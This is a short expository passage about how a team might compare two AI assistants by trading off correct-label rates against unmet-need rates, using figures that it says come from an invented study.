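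When choosing between two good assistants, a team can calculate how much their unmet-need rates would have to differ to change the result. If one assistant has 80% correct labels and the other has 90%, then at the rates from the invented study, the second stays ahead only while its unmet-need rate is below 36.5%, about four points above the study's 32.4%. If the first had only 50% correct labels, the second would stay ahead until its unmet-need rate reached 49%, and few teams would need a user study to choose between them.
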